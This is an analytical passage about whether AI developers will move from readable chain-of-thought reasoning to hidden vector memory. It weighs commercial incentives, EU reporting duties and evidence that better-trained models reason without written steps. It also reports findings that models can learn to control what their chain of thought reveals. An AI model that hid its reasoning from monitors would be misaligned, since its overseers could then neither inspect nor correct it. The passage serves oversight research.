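*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* considers it unlikely that companies would keep using readable reasoning for long if hidden memory turned out to be much better. A commenter expects every leading company to adopt hidden memory once they have dealt with the immediate problems in the model's behaviour, because even the companies most concerned with safety are competing to build the strongest models.

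The Astra episode is some evidence for this view. The reported change to the model's design was far smaller than a switch to hidden memory, but Hashim explains that it was commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Many safety researchers had hoped for a norm against companies giving up any monitorability for performance. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against "a race into unmonitorability". Pachocki also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

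Companies also have commercial reasons to keep text, apart from any concern for safety. Customers use visible reasoning to find out why a model misunderstood them. Developers use it to detect misuse and to train later models. Another commenter on the essay adds that readable reasoning may make models more capable, because a model can look back over its steps, insert a correction, and learn from the improved version. Nearly all the data that companies train on is in natural language, and there is no comparable collection of hidden vectors from which a model could learn to think. According to the essay, no design with long hidden reasoning has worked at scale so far.

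Regulation could affect whether developers adopt hidden memory. According to Constantin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models turns the 2025 paper's request into a report that developers file with the EU's AI Office. A duty to report makes hidden memory harder to adopt quietly, though it doesn't forbid it.

Whether developers should pass only text forward probably depends on how much better models perform with hidden memory. Developers already pass on text summaries to save money, so for long tasks they would mainly have to keep doing this and close the side routes. If hidden memory improved results by only a point or two, the usefulness of text for debugging and regulation might well outweigh the gain. If a model could work for days with hidden memory but only for hours without it, developers would be unlikely to keep to a voluntary norm unless their competitors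 accepted it too.

The benefit of passing only text forward may also shrink, even if nobody adopts hidden memory. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for OpenAI's finding that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without written steps. Better prediction is a basic aim of pretraining, so this happens without anyone deciding to hide the reasoning. More of the reasoning then takes place before the model writes a report. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains, which gives it more control over what the report reveals. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how reasoning without written steps develops in its own models, as OpenAI has done.
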